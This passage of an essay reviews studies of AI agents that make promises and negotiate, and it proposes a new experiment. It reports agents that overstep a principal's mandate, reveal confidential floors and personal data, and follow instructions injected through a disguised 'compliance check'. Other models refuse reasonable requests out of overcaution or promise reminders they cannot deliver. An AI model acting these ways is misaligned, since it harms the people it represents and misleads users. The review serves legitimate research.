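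GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4 percent of its replies under the same conditions and usually explained that it could not do what the user asked. The comparison is inexact because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. Human checks suggest that it sometimes misclassified honest refusals as empty promises. After a cautious correction for this, the open-weight models still failed at least 31.5 percent of the time. They failed less often on requests taken from real voice-assistant commands (26.2 percent) than on requests Tang and colleagues wrote from templates (51.7 percent).

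Telling the models when they would run and what they could remember reduced the failure rate to 25 percent. But when the models had a tool for scheduling reminders, the same information made no difference, and about 15 percent of replies still failed. A stricter instruction to schedule an action before promising it reduced failures in both cases, but also led models to refuse requests for reminders they could have set.

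The most effective remedy was a program that checked each reply and had the model rewrite the faulty ones. It cut the failure rate by 42.5 percentage points when the models had no tools. Rewriting only withdraws the promise, so the user still gets no reminder. In a negotiation, though, the other side would know not to pay for something that would never arrive.

### Plans that the parties fail to carry out

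Two agents can also fail when neither gains from it. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents shared a limited supply of materials such as wood and stone. Each agent had private projects that needed a particular mix. Each agent sent up to five messages, and then both bought materials at the same time. If their combined purchases exceeded the supply of any material, both got nothing for that round.

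This happened in 15.7 percent of rounds over 720 games. The rate was 24.7 percent when the agents' goals conflicted most and 6.9 percent when they were fully compatible. Every model could find the best division alone when it had all the information, so the difficulty was in working together. Agents lost track of what they had committed to, held on to early proposals, or split materials equally when another division would have earned more. Some of these failures may not have been broken agreements, because the agents may never have settled on a plan.

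Talking still helped a great deal, although nothing forced the agents to keep their word. When their goals conflicted most, pairs that could talk earned 63.2 percent of the best possible joint result, compared with 18 percent for pairs that could not. Misleading a partner about a purchase could easily leave both agents with nothing. That risk probably made messages more reliable than in the Diner's Dilemma, where an agent gains when others believe its false announcement.

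### Negotiators that exceed their mandate

The agents in these games and contracts acted for themselves. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests agents that bargain for someone else, for instance over a refund or a hospital bill. In its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the agent may accept a good offer without asking, needs approval for a less good one, and must never go below a floor. The opponent is a fixed program, so every agent faces the same bargaining behaviour.

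Seventeen open-weight models reached 13,755 agreements. In 48 percent of these, the agent had breached at least one duty to its principal by going below the principal's minimum terms, acting without a required approval or revealing confidential information. The share ranged from 18 to 96 percent across models. A simple rule-based agent did its job properly in 92 percent of scenarios, compared with 75 percent for the best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

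Many of these breaches hurt only the principal. Depending on the model, agents revealed the floor in between 2 and 80 percent of negotiations. One told an internet provider that its client would settle for $165 but needed at least $145, and got $145. The rule-based agent normally captured 70 percent of the possible gain, but a single sentence revealing the floor reduced this to zero. Schelling's visible limit helps a negotiator because it is tougher than the principal's real limit, which these agents revealed. Liu's program takes more advantage of such a disclosure than many real opponents would.

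An agreement that the principal never authorised is a greater risk to the other side. Gemma-4-26B-A4B reached agreements in 82 percent of scenarios. It went below the principal's floor in 1 percent of scenarios and acted without a required approval in 10 percent, sometimes by sharing a document. Up to about 13 percent of its agreements may therefore have lacked authority. When the principal raised the floor during the talks, 15 percent of the agreements the 17 models then reached were below the new floor, though most of those would have satisfied the old one.

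Opponents can also manipulate an agent. The models followed instructions hidden in the opponent's messages in 5 to 57 percent of the negotiations that contained such instructions. One message was disguised as an automated compliance check, and Gemma-4-12B responded with its principal's passport number and home address.

Liu added software that blocks any agreement lacking the required approval, much like the technical enforcement of contracts. On the one model tested with it, the software prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements but did not stop the agent from revealing secrets. The study included no closed frontier models, so it does not show how the newest commercial agents would perform.

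Agents can also harm the people they represent by being too cautious. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), 13 models represented a principal while another party pressed them for information or concessions. Nine models harmed their principal in at most about 20 percent of cases. Three others did so in 53.6 to 75.3 percent, mostly by refusing reasonable requests, including the principal's own. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes, so the company has a commercial interest in this problem.

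Li and Shi wrote a prompt with seven rules about loyalty. When Liu gave it to Qwen3.5-9B, the model committed fewer breaches, but it reached agreement in 26 percent of scenarios, down from 59 percent. An owner who picks an agent for its low breach rate may therefore get one that seldom reaches agreement.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents, each with a budget of $100, then haggled over second-hand goods on Slack. The agents could not consult the employees while bargaining or ask them to approve a deal. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

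Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and used only one for the actual exchange. It revealed which one after the participants answered a survey. The participants then brought in their belongings and exchanged them. One employee received the same model of snowboard that he already owned. One agent had arranged a day out with its owner's dog, and the people involved went through with it.

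The exchange provides little evidence about principals who are free to refuse, because its rules limited their choices. The company had promised that participants would exchange what their agents agreed to trade. It also settled the payments itself, adding sales to each person's gift card and subtracting purchases, so buyers never had to decide whether to pay. Sellers could perhaps have kept their goods, but that would have meant disappointing a colleague over an item that typically cost about $12. A workshop owner who finds a cheaper supplier after his agent has ordered €9,000 worth of tubing has a much stronger reason to back out.

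The market suggests that some owners might not notice a bad deal. In some versions, Anthropic secretly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Owners who can't tell that their agent bargained badly have less reason to refuse the deal. Liu cites a second Anthropic trial with employees, Project Swap, which also found that model quality affected prices.

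### An experiment with principals who can refuse

None of these studies varies whether the principal keeps the deal separately from how the agent behaves.

| Experiment | Who gives the promise | Who has to keep it | Whose failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot games | Researchers, in the agent's name | The agent | Performer |
| Repeated games | The agent | The same agent | Performer |
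| ContractSim, performance | Researchers, in the agent's name | The agent | Performer |
| ContractSim, negotiation | The agent | Nobody | Negotiator |
| Requests for later action | The agent | The agent and its tools | Negotiator and performer |
| Shared materials | The agent | The same agent | Negotiator and performer |
| SovereignNegotiation-Bench | The agent, for a simulated principal | Nobody | Negotiator |
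| Loyalty tests by Li and Shi | The agent, for a principal | Nobody | Negotiator |
| Project Deal | The agent, for an employee | The employee and Anthropic | Mainly the negotiator |

The simulated principal in SovereignNegotiation-Bench comes closest, since it can withhold approval or tighten the mandate during the talks. But it never breaks a deal it has authorised.

An experiment could fill this gap by having people sell goods for real money through identical negotiating agents. Before bargaining starts, the researchers would randomly assign each sale to one of four groups and tell both sides which one.

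| | Delivery system always works | Delivery system sometimes fails |
|---|---|---|
| Seller must honour the agent's deal | Almost every sale goes through | Involuntary defection only |
| Seller may refuse after the deal | Voluntary defection only | Both kinds |

After each deal, some sellers would receive a better offer from another buyer, giving those who were free to refuse a reason to do so. The researchers could run the group with only voluntary defection first. If its sellers refused 20 percent of the time, the researchers would then set the delivery system to fail at the same rate. Buyers who knew these rates would face the same 80 percent chance of performance in both groups, so any difference in price between the groups would come from the reason for the doubt.

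Requiring a bond in half of the sales would test another prediction: sellers who could lose money should refuse less often, but the delivery system should fail as often as before. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in performance from 80 to 90 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 200 sales with a bond and 200 without in each group, and more if the same people made several sales. Project Deal produced 186 deals in total.

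A further version could give some agents a price limit that they occasionally exceed. The researchers would then see whether owners refuse unauthorised deals more often than authorised ones, and whether buyers believe an owner who says the agent exceeded its limit.
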